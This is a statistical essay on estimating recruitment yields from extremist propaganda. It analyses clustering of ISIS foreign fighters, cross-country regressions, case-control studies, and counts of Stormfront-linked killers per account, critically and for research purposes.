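Recruits clustered more in some countries than in others. Defense One's *Inside the ISIS Enlistment Files* (2016) analyzed more than 3,500 leaked Islamic State entry forms. It found that three provinces supplied two thirds of the Saudi fighters, while Tunisia's top eight provinces supplied less than two thirds of the Tunisians. Two of the three Saudi provinces, Riyadh and Mecca, are the country's most populous, so even the Saudi figure partly reflects where people live.

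### Relatives, friends and recruiters

The Lisleby recruits lived on or near one street. Higgins reports that they came from different ethnic, economic and religious backgrounds, and that their influence on one another may have mattered most. Many of them admired Abdullah Chaib, a popular local footballer who left for Syria in November 2012 and died there the next month. Six of the young men who followed had attended his old school, and another player described his support for jihad as "contagious". Norway's security service was also looking into whether recruiters from outside the district had been involved, so friendship may not be the whole explanation.

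Family ties are common in larger samples too. Bergen and colleagues found that just under a third of their 604 Western militants had a family connection to jihad. Not all of these connections reflect recruitment by relatives, because about a third were marriages, and many of those couples married only after reaching Syria. More relevantly, over half of the people with a family connection, or roughly one in six of all 604, had a relative who had also left to fight. For example, Abdelhamid Abaaoud, the chief planner of the November 2015 Paris attacks, recruited his 13-year-old brother.

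The most direct test of personal networks against other explanations comes from Germany. In *German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq*, Reynolds (2016) profiled 99 of the roughly 700 people who had left the country and mapped whom each of them knew before departure. Nearly 60 per cent of the fighters came from just nine cities. He reasoned that if most recruiting happened online, they should be spread evenly across Germany, or at least across its Muslim population.

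Seventy-one of the 99 had known at least one of the others before leaving. When Reynolds added links to recruiters, preachers and Salafist organisations (Salafism is a strict, literalist form of Islam), 79 of the 99 belonged to a single network. Among the 20 outside it, press reports confirmed recruitment through social media in only four cases. Reynolds judged that another four had probably joined through people they met in person.

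Reynolds and Hafez (2017), in *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq*, concluded that personal ties largely explained who went to fight. They found only modest support for the theory that poor integration into German society drove recruitment, and little for the theory that social media radicalised recruits.

The method probably exaggerated these connections. Reynolds began with news searches and followed the names of friends and associates that each article mentioned, so a fighter with friends in the movement was easier to find than a loner. One check is a study by Germany's domestic intelligence service, which had access to police and intelligence files. It linked 79 per cent of the fighters it examined to the Salafist scene. But a link could mean no more than attending a seminar or a particular mosque, so it is weaker evidence of friendship.

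Neither study compared the fighters with Salafists who stayed home. If those who stayed were just as well connected, knowing other Salafists would not explain why some people left. A case-control design, which compares recruits with a sample of the population they came from, could test this.

In *Localism as Secrecy*, Rosenblatt (2020) avoided the bias of press reports by using the same leaked forms. The forms included a question about who could vouch for the recruit, and Rosenblatt treated two recruits as connected if they named the same person. He compared 519 fighters who had lived in or visited Europe with 1,059 who had lived in or visited the Arabian Peninsula.

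In the European sample, the odds that two fighters shared a referee were about 11 times as high if they came from the same country, but coming from the same country did not raise the odds in the Arabian sample. Rosenblatt's explanation is that police pressure in Europe forced recruitment into small local groups, while people in the Gulf could organise more openly across borders.

But 53 per cent of the European sample did not share a referee with anyone, compared with 40 per cent of the Arabian sample. Rosenblatt thinks it unlikely that these Europeans joined entirely on their own. He suggests that many were recruited one to one, probably online, because recruiting so many individually in person would have been difficult. The forms do not record how anyone was recruited, and he presents this explanation as an idea for others to test.

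The 53 per cent may also be too high. A recruit could have given his referee's real name while his friend gave a nom de guerre, and Rosenblatt could not match every alias. The leak also left out most foreign fighters, so a recruit's friend may be missing from the sample.

Clusters can also form without friends recruiting each other. Perliger and Milton identified the main recruitment contact for each of 300 people. For nearly half, it was a representative of an armed group. Friends and relatives were less common. One active recruiter could therefore produce a cluster of people who barely knew one another.

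### What clustering does to an estimate

Suppose a country has many towns of equal size, with an average of one recruit per town. If people join independently and every town has the same underlying rate, the number of recruits per town follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unrelated events. The share of towns with no recruits is then:

P(0) = e^(−m)

Here m is the average number of recruits per town. With m = 1, 37 per cent of towns have none.

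The negative binomial distribution allows for clustering. It has the same average but adds a dispersion parameter, k, and a smaller k means that recruits are concentrated in fewer towns. The share of towns with none becomes:

P(0) = (1 + m/k)^(−k)

With m = 1 and k = 0.1, this is 11 to the power −0.1, or 79 per cent. The next table compares the two distributions.

| Recruits in a town | Share of towns, independent recruitment | Share of towns, clustered recruitment (k = 0.1) |
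|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 79% |
| One | 37% | 7% |
| Two to nine | 26% | 11% |
| Ten or more | 0.00001% | 3% |

In the clustered case, the 3 per cent of towns with ten or more recruits supply nearly half of the total.

The value k = 0.1 is only an illustration, but Lisleby shows why a correction for clustering is needed. Perliger and Milton cite an estimate of 150 fighters from Norway. If Norway's 5.2 million people lived in districts of 6,000, there would be about 870 districts with an average of 0.17 recruits each. If people were recruited independently at a uniform rate, the chance of any district producing eight or more would be about one in 70 million. With k = 0.1, we would expect 0.8 such districts, so one like Lisleby would be unsurprising. This single extreme district is enough to reject the model of independent, uniform recruitment, though not to estimate k.

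Scaling up from a hub therefore greatly overestimates the national total. At Lisleby's rate of one recruit per 750 residents, Norway would have had about 6,900 recruits, 46 times the estimate of 150. Reporters wrote about Lisleby because so many people had left, so its rate was bound to be unusually high.

A town with no recruits is just as misleading. If k stayed at 0.1, half of all towns would have none even if the average were 100 per town. To estimate a national rate from local data, an analyst has to choose the towns before knowing how many recruits each produced, and include the towns that produced none.

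Clustering also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Under the Poisson distribution, the variance of the count in each town equals its average, m. Under the negative binomial, it is:

variance = m + m²/k

With a mean of m = 1 recruit per town and a dispersion parameter of k = 0.1, the variance is 11 instead of 1, and the interval is √11, or 3.3, times as wide. Suppose a study of 100 towns finds 100 recruits. The usual 95 per cent interval for the expected total is about 80 to 120, but allowing for clustering widens it to about 35 to 165. Those 100 recruits provide only as much information as about nine independent ones. An analyst can get a suitable interval by repeatedly resampling whole towns instead of individual recruits. Recalculating the rate without the largest hub shows how much the result depends on it.

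For the 300 Americans who left or tried to leave for Syria or Iraq, correcting for clustering is probably less important than the definition of exposure, which changed the yield fivefold. If clustering quadrupled the variance, the interval around the raw yield of 4.9 per million would widen only from 4.3–5.5 to 3.8–6.0.

Resampling towns may still not be enough, because one organisation can recruit in several towns. Twenty of Reynolds's 99 fighters had belonged to Millatu Ibrahim, a Salafist group with members in several German cities. After the government banned it in May 2012, about 30 members left the country, and most of them eventually reached Syria. Treating fighters from different cities as independent would miss this connection.

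### Did personal ties or propaganda come first?

Recruits in these clusters may have been recruited through personal ties, with propaganda only playing a supporting role. Alternatively, the first person in each group may have been persuaded by propaganda and then brought in friends. Both explanations would produce the same map of hubs.

The strongest evidence for personal ties is that some hubs existed before the Islamic State's online campaign. Chaib left Lisleby in 2012, before the campaign had properly begun. Rosenblatt cites research that found many potential recruits for radical Salafist groups among young people in Molenbeek almost a decade before the Islamic State existed. The Soufan Center describes Derna in Libya and the Pankisi Gorge in Georgia as long-time sources of foreign fighters. Recruits also clustered before social media. In a 2004 study that Rosenblatt cites, 75 per cent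 of 175 al-Qaeda members had joined with at least one other person.

Propaganda was available everywhere but recruitment happened in only a few places, which shows that propaganda was not sufficient to cause recruitment. It could still have been necessary in every hub, just as every building fire needs oxygen even though the presence of oxygen does not explain why some buildings burn down and others do not.

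The German cases also show how hard it is to separate the effects of propaganda from those of personal contact. Millatu Ibrahim began as an online organisation and later opened a mosque. One of its leaders, the former rapper Denis Cuspert, radicalised under preachers he knew in person, then recorded jihadist songs that spread online. Bergen and colleagues describe a 19-year-old in Belgium who joined the radical group Sharia4Belgium through a neighbour. Before he left for Syria, the group put him through a 24-week programme that included videos by the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

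A simple model shows why the order matters. Suppose each recruit persuades R others on average, with R below 1. One initial recruit then leads to an average total, including himself, of:

total = 1 / (1 − R)

If R is 0.75, each initial recruit leads on average to a group of four. The 300 Americans would then consist of 75 initial recruits and 225 people who followed them. If propaganda had won over all 75, it would be directly or indirectly responsible for all 300. But if the recruits had had no friends to persuade, a campaign with the same audience would have gained only 75, a yield of about 1.2 per million instead of 4.9.

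Propaganda could have a large effect even if it only supported recruitment through personal contacts. Suppose personal contacts supplied every initial recruit, but propaganda made their friends easier to persuade and so raised R from 0.5 to 0.75. The average group would grow from two recruits to four, so half of all recruits would owe their decision to propaganda.

The distribution of recruits among towns cannot show whether recruits persuaded their friends to join. Persuasion can produce a negative binomial pattern, but so can people joining independently at rates that differ between towns. Mitts found a similar difference between areas in support for the Islamic State on Twitter, which was more common where the far-right vote was high.

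Better evidence would come from dated histories of each group, showing when each member first saw propaganda, first met another recruit and decided to go. If propaganda usually came first, the first recruit in each town should have watched it before meeting anyone in the movement. Towns with more viewers should also have produced more separate groups, not just larger ones. A sudden loss of access to propaganda would be another test. If propaganda supplied the first recruits, few new groups should form afterwards, although existing ones might keep growing for a while. If it mainly helped recruits persuade their friends, groups should keep forming but stay smaller.

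### Younger and more isolated suspects

The studies of Western recruits described here cover people who left, or tried to leave, by early 2016. Many of the suspects European police have arrested since 2024 are teenagers, and some seem to have had little in-person contact with other extremists. If most of them acted independently, this wave would be less clustered, and a Poisson distribution might describe it reasonably well.

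Someone travelling to Syria needed a route and often a person to vouch for him, while someone planning an attack at home may need neither, and any friend he tells could report him. A shift from travel to domestic plots could therefore make recruits look more isolated even if propaganda had become no more persuasive.

Teenagers who seem isolated in their home towns may belong to the same online group. Five suspects in five countries who talked every day in one chat would look independent on a map, but statistically they would be as much a cluster as five friends from one street. An analyst should therefore count suspects per chat group as well as per town. The evidence for clustering would weaken only if both counts came close to a Poisson distribution.

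## Comparing yields between countries

The Islamic State's propaganda crossed borders easily, and the group translated it into many languages. Yet the number of foreign fighters per million Muslim residents varied more than 10,000-fold between countries. If recruitment depended mainly on how many people saw the material, countries with similar access to it should have had similar rates.

Strictly speaking, these are base rates and not yields, because nobody has surveyed exposure to the propaganda across all these countries.

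### Rates per resident and per Muslim resident

*What Explains the Flow of Foreign Fighters to ISIS?*, by Benmelech and Klor, provides the widest set of rates. It uses counts for 65 countries from the Soufan Group, a security consultancy whose later report appeared in December 2015. The table shows six of these countries, with the Muslim populations implied by the paper's rates. Those populations seem to combine the Pew Research Center's Muslim shares for 2010 with total populations for 2014.

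| Country | Fighters, to late 2015 | Residents, 2014 | Fighters per million residents | Muslim residents | Fighters per million Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 70 | 5.5 million | 13 | 44,000 | 1,591 |
| Belgium | 470 | 11.2 million | 42 | 670,000 | 699 |
| Tunisia | 6,000 | 11.0 million | 546 | 11.0 million | 547 |
| France | 1,700 | 66 million | 26 | 5.0 million | 342 |
| United States | 150 | 319 million | 0.5 | 2.6 million | 59 |
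| Algeria | 170 | 39 million | 4 | 38 million | 4.5 |

Tunisia's rate per resident is 43 times Finland's, but Finland's rate per Muslim resident is almost three times Tunisia's. The rate per Muslim resident is closer to a yield, because Muslims were the group's main audience, but it is sensitive to errors in the population estimate where few Muslims live. If Finland had three times as many Muslims as the table lists, it would fall from first place among the 65 countries to eighth. Converts also raise the rate, since someone who converted shortly before leaving is counted among those who left but was probably never counted in the Muslim population.

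The fighter counts are uncertain as well. Benmelech and Klor note that France had roughly 1,000 fighters at the time, not 1,700, and that Tunisia later lowered its own estimate. The figure of 150 for the United States matches an FBI total from early 2015 that included people who had only tried to go. But these errors are small compared with the differences between countries. India, Indonesia and Pakistan together had 793 fighters and over 560 million Muslims. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Sweden together had more than 900 fighters and fewer than 1.4 million Muslims, a rate roughly 450 times as high.

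### What the regressions found

Benmelech and Klor used regressions, which estimate how the number of fighters varies with one trait of a country while holding the other measured traits constant. They concluded that countries sent more fighters if they had larger Muslim populations, were richer, or were more ethnically homogeneous. They found no sign that inequality increased recruitment. Higher unemployment was associated with more fighters in the full sample, but in most of their regressions this link disappeared once they excluded countries that were at least a third Muslim. They reported that political characteristics made no difference. They attributed the overall pattern to ideology and the difficulty Muslim immigrants have in assimilating into homogeneous Western societies.

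Some of these conclusions hold in only some of the four versions of the analysis. The next table gives the results for all countries with the full set of controls, using GDP per head as the measure of wealth.

| What the model explains | Countries | With ten times the Muslim population | Richer countries | Countries with fewer political rights | Ethnically diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
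| Whether a country had any fighters | 155 | More likely to have some | More likely to have some | No clear link | No clear link |
| Logarithm of one plus the number of fighters | 141 | 3.5 times the fighters | More fighters | More fighters | Fewer fighters |
| Logarithm of the number, only for countries with at least one | 60 | 7 times the fighters | No clear link | No clear link | Fewer fighters |
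| Number of fighters, in a model designed for counts | 141 | 19 times the fighters | More fighters | More fighters | Fewer fighters (weak evidence) |

The claim that politics made no difference is too strong, because countries with fewer political rights sent more fighters in two of the four models. The evidence for the assimilation argument is also weaker than it seems. The argument concerns countries where Muslims are a minority, but when Benmelech and Klor kept only countries that were less than a third Muslim, just one of the four models still showed a clear link with ethnic homogeneity. In the count model, the estimate changed sign.

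Much of the disagreement between the models comes from how they treat countries with no fighters. The data include 108 of these, well over half of the countries with a usable figure. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers often add one to every count before taking logs. A rise from 0 fighters to 9 is then treated as equal to a rise from 100 to 1,009, because both multiply "one plus the number" by ten. The result therefore depends heavily on what separates countries with no fighters from countries with a handful. A count model gives more weight to the countries that sent hundreds or thousands.

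This can reverse a conclusion about yields. If every country had the same rate per Muslim resident, one with ten times as many Muslims would have ten times as many fighters. According to the second model in the table it would have only 3.5 times as many, so its rate would be about a third as high. According to the count model it would have 19 times as many, and its rate would nearly double, although the margin of error on that estimate includes no change at all. (Both comparisons hold total population constant.)

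The link with wealth is clear when countries with no fighters are included, but uncertain when they are excluded. Wealth may help explain why a country had any fighters at all, while explaining little about how many it had. Some countries listed as having no fighters may have had a few who went unrecorded because the security service was weak or there was little press coverage. Another 20 countries, including Bangladesh and Yemen, were known to have fighters but had no count, and are in the first model but not the other three.

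A 2020 study began with 194 countries, excluded 34 because of missing data, and used figures for 27,223 fighters from 75 countries. It found more fighters from countries that were predominantly Muslim, had more education, or were going through political instability. A country's level of democracy made no difference. The study examined numbers of fighters rather than rates. Most fighters came from Muslim countries, but rates per Muslim resident can still be highest where few Muslims live, which is consistent with the high rates in Finland and Belgium.

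In *Transnational Terrorist Recruitment*, World Bank researchers Brockmeyer, Joubert and colleagues (2021) compared groups within each country rather than comparing countries with one another. They used leaked Islamic State entry forms for 3,965 men from 61 countries, and 2,931 of the forms were complete enough to analyse. They divided each country's recruits into three groups by education and compared the number in each group with the unemployment rate at that level of education. This cancels out anything that affects a whole country equally, such as its government or its distance from Syria.

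On average, unemployment had no clear link with recruitment. In countries closer to Syria, however, a group whose unemployment rate was one percentage point higher had roughly 15 per cent more recruits, while in countries more than 2,500 miles away it had roughly 20 per cent fewer. Brockmeyer and colleagues think the cost of the journey is the most likely reason. Unemployment may make people more willing to leave, but many recruits paid for their own travel, and someone without a job may not be able to afford a long flight. Travel costs might also help explain why richer countries sent more fighters in Benmelech and Klor's data.

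The two sets of results differ because the studies compared different things, not because they used different data. When Brockmeyer and colleagues added up the forms by country and repeated Benmelech and Klor's analysis, they found similar predictors. Both findings can be true, since a rich country can send more fighters than a poor one even if, in both countries, recruits come disproportionately from groups with high unemployment.

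### Countries and individuals

Ecological inference means inferring the traits of individuals from the traits of the places they live in, and it can give the wrong answer even when every figure is correct. Suppose two countries have a million Muslim residents each. In the rich country, 200 of the 200,000 poor residents become fighters, and so do 200 of the 800,000 who are better off. In the poor country, 40 of the 800,000 poor residents become fighters, and so do 2 of the 200,000 who are better off. The rich country has 400 fighters and the poor one has 42, which makes wealth look like a cause of recruitment. Yet poor residents are four times as likely as better-off residents to become fighters in the rich country, and five times as likely in the poor one.

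The same problem affects a surprising result about online support. Ceron, Curini and Iacus, in *ISIS at Its Apogee*, classified 26.2 million Arabic tweets about the Islamic State from July 2014 to January 2015, and compared the tone in 61 countries with the number of fighters from each. Countries with a more favourable tone had fewer fighters. In their model, when the share of favourable tweets among those that took a side rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected number of fighters fell by more than half. They suggest that sympathisers who find nobody who agrees with them feel isolated and leave to join the group, and they warn that removing supporters' accounts could have the same effect.

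That claim is about individuals, but the evidence compares countries, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an ecological fallacy. The favourable share also falls when more opponents join the discussion, even if sympathisers are no more isolated than before. This happened over time in their data, where the share averaged 25 per cent but was only 13 per cent on the busiest days. A country that lost many young men to Syria might have had a lower share because the losses drew more opponents into the discussion. Ceron and colleagues tested for reverse causation by replacing the tweets with 2013 survey answers on suicide attacks. They found the same negative link, but the test covered only 22 countries.

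### Comparing recruits with their neighbours

Learning what kinds of people joined requires data on people who did not. An ordinary survey is not enough on its own, because recruits are so rare that it would include too few of them. Cerina, Barrie and colleagues solved this problem in *Explaining Recruitment to Extremism* by using a case-control design, which epidemiologists use to study rare diseases.

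Their cases were 1,051 men in the leaked entry forms who came from Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia or Yemen. The controls were 5,093 Muslim men from the same countries who had answered the Arab Barometer, a survey of public opinion. Both sources recorded age, education, marital status and work. Combining them creates a file in which about one man in six is a recruit, so the model has to correct for how heavily the file over-represents recruits. In its simple form it is:

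logit(p) = log(P₁/P₀) + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a man in the combined file is a recruit, and logit(p) is the logarithm of his odds, p/(1 − p). P₁ is the share of all recruits who are in the file, and P₀ is the share of all non-recruits who are in it. Each x is a trait, such as being married, and each β is how much that trait raises or lowers the log-odds. β₀ is the starting level, which is the same for everyone.

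Suppose a country has 1,000 recruits and a million other men, and the file contains 500 of each. The probability of being in the file is then 0.5 for recruits (P₁) and 0.0005 for other men (P₀), so recruits are 1,000 times as likely to be in it. A man whose odds of being a recruit are even in the file has real odds of 1 to 1,000. The term log(P₁/P₀) corrects for this inflation.

Cerina and colleagues also allowed for recruits among the controls, since a man could have answered the survey and later left for Syria. The expected number is the size of the survey multiplied by the recruitment rate. The 589 Tunisian controls would include about one future recruit at their rate of 2 per 1,000 for Tunisia, and the 551 Egyptian controls would include 0.02 at their rate of 4 per 100,000 for Egypt. The correction changes little here, but it would matter if the controls came from a small group with a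 high recruitment rate.

The last correction is for geography, because men from the same area share influences that the forms do not record, and neighbouring areas tend to be alike. The model gives each area its own adjustment and pulls it towards those of neighbouring areas. Similarity between neighbours accounted for almost 90 per cent of the unexplained variation between provinces across the nine countries, but only 15 and 19 per cent of that between districts within Egypt and Tunisia. Most of the unexplained differences between districts were therefore local, as they would be if recruitment depended on particular towns and friendship groups.

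In the combined results for the nine countries, men were more likely to join if they were young, had a university education and were not in low-status activity, which Cerina and colleagues define as unemployment or manual or agricultural work. They describe the typical high-risk man as in his early twenties. Status mattered far more than education, whose separate effect was small and uncertain. Unmarried, university-educated men of high status who were no longer studying were the most likely to join, at a predicted rate of about 5 per 10,000, or 23 times that of an average man.

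Cerina and colleagues also tested relative deprivation, the idea that people rebel when they get less than they expected. They looked at men who had been to university but were unemployed or in low-status work. In Egypt, these men were among the most likely to join. In Tunisia, the odds of joining were about 20 times as high for higher-status graduates as for these men. A profile of recruits from one country could therefore mislead an analyst working on the other. The Egyptian result is weaker because it rests on 66 recruits, compared with 426 for Tunisia, and the model could not reliably separate high-risk from low-risk Egyptians.

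These findings seem to conflict with those of Brockmeyer and colleagues, who found that in countries near Syria, education groups with more unemployment had more recruits. Both can be true, because a group's unemployment rate doesn't show whether its recruits were unemployed. When jobs for graduates become scarce, the graduates who leave may be those who still have work but see no future in it.

The method cannot estimate the overall rate of recruitment, so Cerina and colleagues had to supply the 2 per 1,000 and the 4 per 100,000 themselves. They did not test how much an error in these figures would distort the results. The predictions for unusual men also need care. For Tunisia, the model gives its highest-risk profile, an 18-year-old with a university education and a high-status position, a 4 per cent chance of joining, but few such people exist.

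A similar design could help estimate a causal yield if recruits' files and the survey both recorded exposure to propaganda, but the leaked forms had no question about it.

### Was exposure the limiting factor?

Part of the variation between countries could come from differences in who saw the propaganda. Language is one possible cause, since research cited by Ceron and colleagues found that accounts supporting the Islamic State used Arabic in over 90 per cent of cases. This might help to explain the low rates in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, but it cannot explain why Finland's rate per Muslim resident was 350 times Algeria's.

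Countries that share a language provide a better test. Tunisia's rate was about 15 times Morocco's and 120 times Algeria's, although Arabic is spoken in all three. Britain's was more than four times that of the United States. If half of Tunisia's Muslims had seen some of the propaganda, the yield per exposed person would be the same in Algeria only if 0.4 per cent of Algeria's Muslims had seen any. Internet access and news coverage differed far less than that between the two countries, so most of the gap must come from what happened after exposure. Even if Tunisia's true count were half the published one, its rate would still be 60 times Algeria's.

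Exposure could still have mattered within each country. *Transnational terrorism and the internet* (Do, Gomez-Parra and Rijkers, 2023) compared parts of Tunisia using census data and the Islamic State's personnel records, and found that areas with more internet access supplied more recruits, mainly among younger people. Because areas with good access differ from others in many ways, the study also used the frequency of lightning strikes to predict access. Lightning damages network equipment but has no obvious effect on interest in jihad, and access predicted this way was still linked to recruitment. Lightning may still vary with terrain or distance from cities, which could affect recruitment in other ways. Ceron and colleagues also found more fighters from countries where broadband was more common.

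Internet access also lets people talk to recruiters and plan a journey, so even the Tunisian result does not isolate the effect of watching propaganda. It is still evidence that more exposure would have made some difference. More people online probably meant more recruits in Tunisia, while a similar increase in Algeria would have produced far fewer additional recruits.

These gaps make it risky to use one country's yield to estimate another's. Among Americans who saw the beheading footage, the raw yield was 4.9 per million. The American rate per Muslim resident was a twelfth of Belgium's and 13 times Algeria's. If Muslims in all three countries saw similar amounts of propaganda, the American yield would be too low for Belgium and too high for Algeria, by a factor of more than ten in each case.

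## Checking the estimate against Stormfront's long record

Stormfront is a useful second case because its audience is easier to count than the audience for a video. Posting on most of the forum required an account, so its record includes a running total of accounts since the early 2000s, as well as more than two decades of dated posts. The forum also had no territory for members to move to, so those who wanted to act on their beliefs had to do it at home.

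Stormfront's record may now be closed, because by 2026 the site no longer loaded. The former Klan leader Don Black opened the forum in 1995, and it was still freely accessible in January 2025, when *FASCIST-O-METER* (2025) put it at more than 300,000 users and 14 million posts. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected every public post up to November 2024 and found that only 1,784 accounts had posted that year.

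### The list behind "nearly 100" killings

The best-known figure on Stormfront and violence comes from the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American civil rights group that monitors extremists. In April 2014, it announced that registered Stormfront users had murdered almost 100 people in five years (SPLC, 2014). The full report, Beirich's *White Homicide Worldwide*, names six killers from that period, whose victims total 92.

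| Killer | Date | People killed | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Poplawski | April 2009 | 3 | Police officers who came to his mother's house |
| Curtis Maynard | April 2010 | 1 | His former wife |
| Anders Breivik | July 2011 | 77 | People at a government building and a political youth camp in Norway |
| Jason Ready | May 2012 | 4 | His girlfriend and three members of her family |
| Luka Magnotta | May 2012 | 1 | A Chinese immigrant in Canada |
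| Wade Page | August 2012 | 6 | People at a Sikh temple |

Breivik alone accounts for 84 per cent of the deaths. A yield counts killers rather than deaths, so A is at most six.

The count may be lower, because not all six clearly killed for the cause. Beirich describes the deaths as bias-related, but Maynard shot his former wife, and Ready shot his girlfriend and her family. Magnotta had complained on the forum that white people had no countries of their own, but that doesn't establish why he killed. Poplawski's case is mixed. The police came because of an argument with his mother, but he was waiting for them with a rifle, and he had posted a picture of his Nazi tattoo. Only Breivik and Page plainly chose political or racial targets. The count is two on a strict definition, three with Poplawski, and six if it includes every killer with an account.

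The killings are public record, but the evidence linking some of the killers to forum accounts comes mainly from research by the SPLC, which campaigns against groups like Stormfront. Techdirt reports that a federal grand jury indicted the SPLC in April 2026 on fraud and money-laundering charges over alleged secret payments to informants in extremist groups. The SPLC denies the charges, which do not concern the 2014 list.

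The list could also be too short, because it would leave out any killer whose username nobody traced. Other killers used different sites, so they belong in a count for the online far right but not in Stormfront's. Frazier Glenn Miller, whom prosecutors charged with three murders the week the report came out, had written more than 12,000 posts on a rival forum.

### Killers per account and per account-year

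Beirich reports that Stormfront had about 286,000 registered accounts in 2014. Six killers would be a raw yield of 21 per million accounts, three would be 10, and two would be 7. With so few cases, chance matters a great deal, and a count of six is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 2.2 to 13.1, or 8 to 46 per million. Counting the 92 deaths instead of the six killers would give 322 per million, which is 15 times too high.

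These rates divide five years of killings by the number of accounts at the end of the period. An account-year, meaning one account open for one year, allows for the forum's growth. According to The Washington Times (2017), the forum had 30,000 members in 2005. SPLC's *Largest White Supremacist Site May Have Been Hacked* (2012) gives a claimed total of 240,000 for February 2012. If membership grew steadily between those dates, there were about 150,000 accounts at the start of 2009. The average was then 195,000 over the 3.1 years to February 2012, and 263,000 over the 2.2 years from then to the report:

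195,000 × 3.1 + 263,000 × 2.2 ≈ 1.18 million account-years

Six killers are 5.1 per million account-years, and three are 2.5.

Beirich writes that the murder rate began to accelerate rapidly in early 2009. She names four earlier killers, between 1999 and 2008, so the number per calendar year rose. But the forum had only 5,000 members in January 2002 and 23,000 two years later. By the same method, it had accumulated about 430,000 account-years before 2009, which gives roughly nine killers per million account-years. The rate per account-year therefore seems to have fallen after 2008, although with ten killers in total the difference could easily be chance.

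For comparison, the United States had roughly 50 murders per million residents a year in this period. At that rate, 1.18 million account-years would produce nearly 60. Less than half of Stormfront's visitors lived in the United States, and murder is rarer in most of Europe, but the expected number would still be in the dozens. The list has only six, probably because it leaves out most of the ordinary murders that account holders committed or because most of the accounts belonged to people who had long since left. Either way, domestic killings like Maynard's are not evidence that members were unusually violent. But attacks like Breivik's and Page's are so rare in the general population that even two among 286,000 accounts could be far more than expected.

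### Dormant accounts, duplicates and silent readers

Most of the 286,000 accounts were inactive, and fewer than 1,800 members logged on in a typical day. De Kock and colleagues found 97,430 accounts that had ever posted publicly, with a median of three posts each. Using posters instead of all accounts as the denominator triples the yield. The number of posters in 2014 could be lower than 97,430, because some first posted later, or higher, because the 9.3 million public posts fall well short of the 14 million that the forum claimed.

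Duplicate accounts also make the yield per person higher than the yield per account. Poplawski, Magnotta and Page each had more than one username. If members had 1.5 accounts on average, the 286,000 accounts belonged to about 191,000 people.

Unregistered readers have the opposite effect. The forum's homepage often showed up to 100 times as many unregistered visitors as active members, with a peak of 282,293 people online on 30 November 2022. Much of this traffic may have been automated, given how few accounts were still posting. The table uses an illustrative figure of ten readers per account.

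| Denominator | Number | Six killers, per million | Three killers, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that ever posted publicly | 97,430 | 62 | 31 |
| People, at 1.5 accounts each | 191,000 | 31 | 16 |
| Registered accounts | 286,000 | 21 | 10 |
| Accounts plus ten readers for each | 3.1 million | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The highest rate is over 30 times the lowest. The bottom row is too low if any killers read the forum without joining, because the SPLC looked for registered users.

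### What members wrote

Beirich lists signs the killers shared, such as more than 18 months on racist sites and a marked rise or fall in posting before the attack. Many harmless members may have shown the same signs, but the report has no comparison group to show whether they did.

The criminologist Ryan Scrivens made such a comparison using 3,000 posts from violent extremists, non-violent extremists and a general sample of users on a Stormfront sub-forum. GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022) summarises the study. Scrivens coded the posts for ideology, personal grievances and attempts to mobilise people for violence. Ideological posts against out-groups were common in all three samples, so such posts are a weak indicator of who becomes violent.

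*Differentiating Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens, 2022) used logistic regression to test whether violence was related to when users joined the forum and how much they posted. A later study, described in GNET (2024), compared violent and non-violent users on the sub-forum's busiest days. Such comparisons could help an investigator decide which users to look at first. They can't measure the forum's effect, because both groups had been on the forum. They also can't give a yield, because the researchers deliberately included far more violent users than a random sample would contain.

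If a forum makes its members more violent, their language might change the longer they stay. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024) found that individual users' posts became more violent over time on a forum for incels, men who define themselves by their lack of a sexual partner and often blame women for it. General talk of violence increased, but talk of violence against particular targets became less common, which is not what one would expect of people preparing attacks.

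The same measurement is difficult on Stormfront because three posts are too few to show a trend, and users who choose to stay for years may differ from the rest. Cleaning the data can also remove the most relevant people. *Interactive Search and Exploration in Online Discussion Forums Using Multimodal Embeddings* (2019) used a collection of about two million Stormfront posts, but dropped every suspended user and everyone with fewer than three posts, leaving 29,279 users. Dropping suspended users would exclude Maynard, whom the forum had banned.

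De Kock and colleagues' expert annotators identified 399 words that mark a writer as a Stormfront insider. A language model may rate a new member who picks up these words as more extreme, even if his intentions have not changed.

### Iron March

Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that operated from 2011 to 2017, was more militant than Stormfront and far smaller, with a few thousand accounts at most. According to Vice's *Fascist Forge, the Online Neo-Nazi Recruitment Forum, Is Down*, members founded the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen there, and the group killed five people in three incidents in 2017.

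If the forum had 2,000 accounts and one member was responsible for each incident, the yield would be 1,500 killers per million accounts, about 70 times Stormfront's 21. That is probably too high, because people could join Atomwaffen without ever having used Iron March. The incidents are also clustered, since they all trace back to one group. Even a much smaller gap could come from self-selection. The same caution applies to *Big Trouble on Small Forums* (2026), in which the advocacy group GPAHE describes newer small forums as key drivers of violence.

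In 2019 someone leaked Iron March's database, including its members' registration details and private messages. Such a leak can solve much of the counting problem, because it helps researchers spot duplicates and includes members who never posted. Finding out which members later acted is harder, since it means matching usernames to real people. In *Ethical conundrums*, Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) describe how they obtained ethics approval to study hacked far-right data, and warn that trying to identify the people behind pseudonyms could seriously harm the users and the researchers. They note that journalists and activists have used leaked data much more readily than academics.

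### Did the forum cause killings or prevent them?

The SPLC argued that Stormfront nurtured future killers and gave them moral support. But a forum might instead keep angry people from acting, by giving them company and somewhere to complain.

Several facts that seem to support the SPLC fit both views. Page had been registered for more than ten years before his attack, Breivik for almost three, and Poplawski for 20 months. Those periods could have been a slow radicalisation or a long delay. Poplawski and Ready had logged on within hours of killing, but a daily visitor will have logged on shortly before anything he does.

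Traffic is no better as evidence. Attacks also bring people to the forum, so violence may be driving traffic when the two rise together. In the 24 hours after Breivik's attack, 4,481 members were online, a record at the time of the report. Black said that visits more than doubled after another member killed people in 2000.

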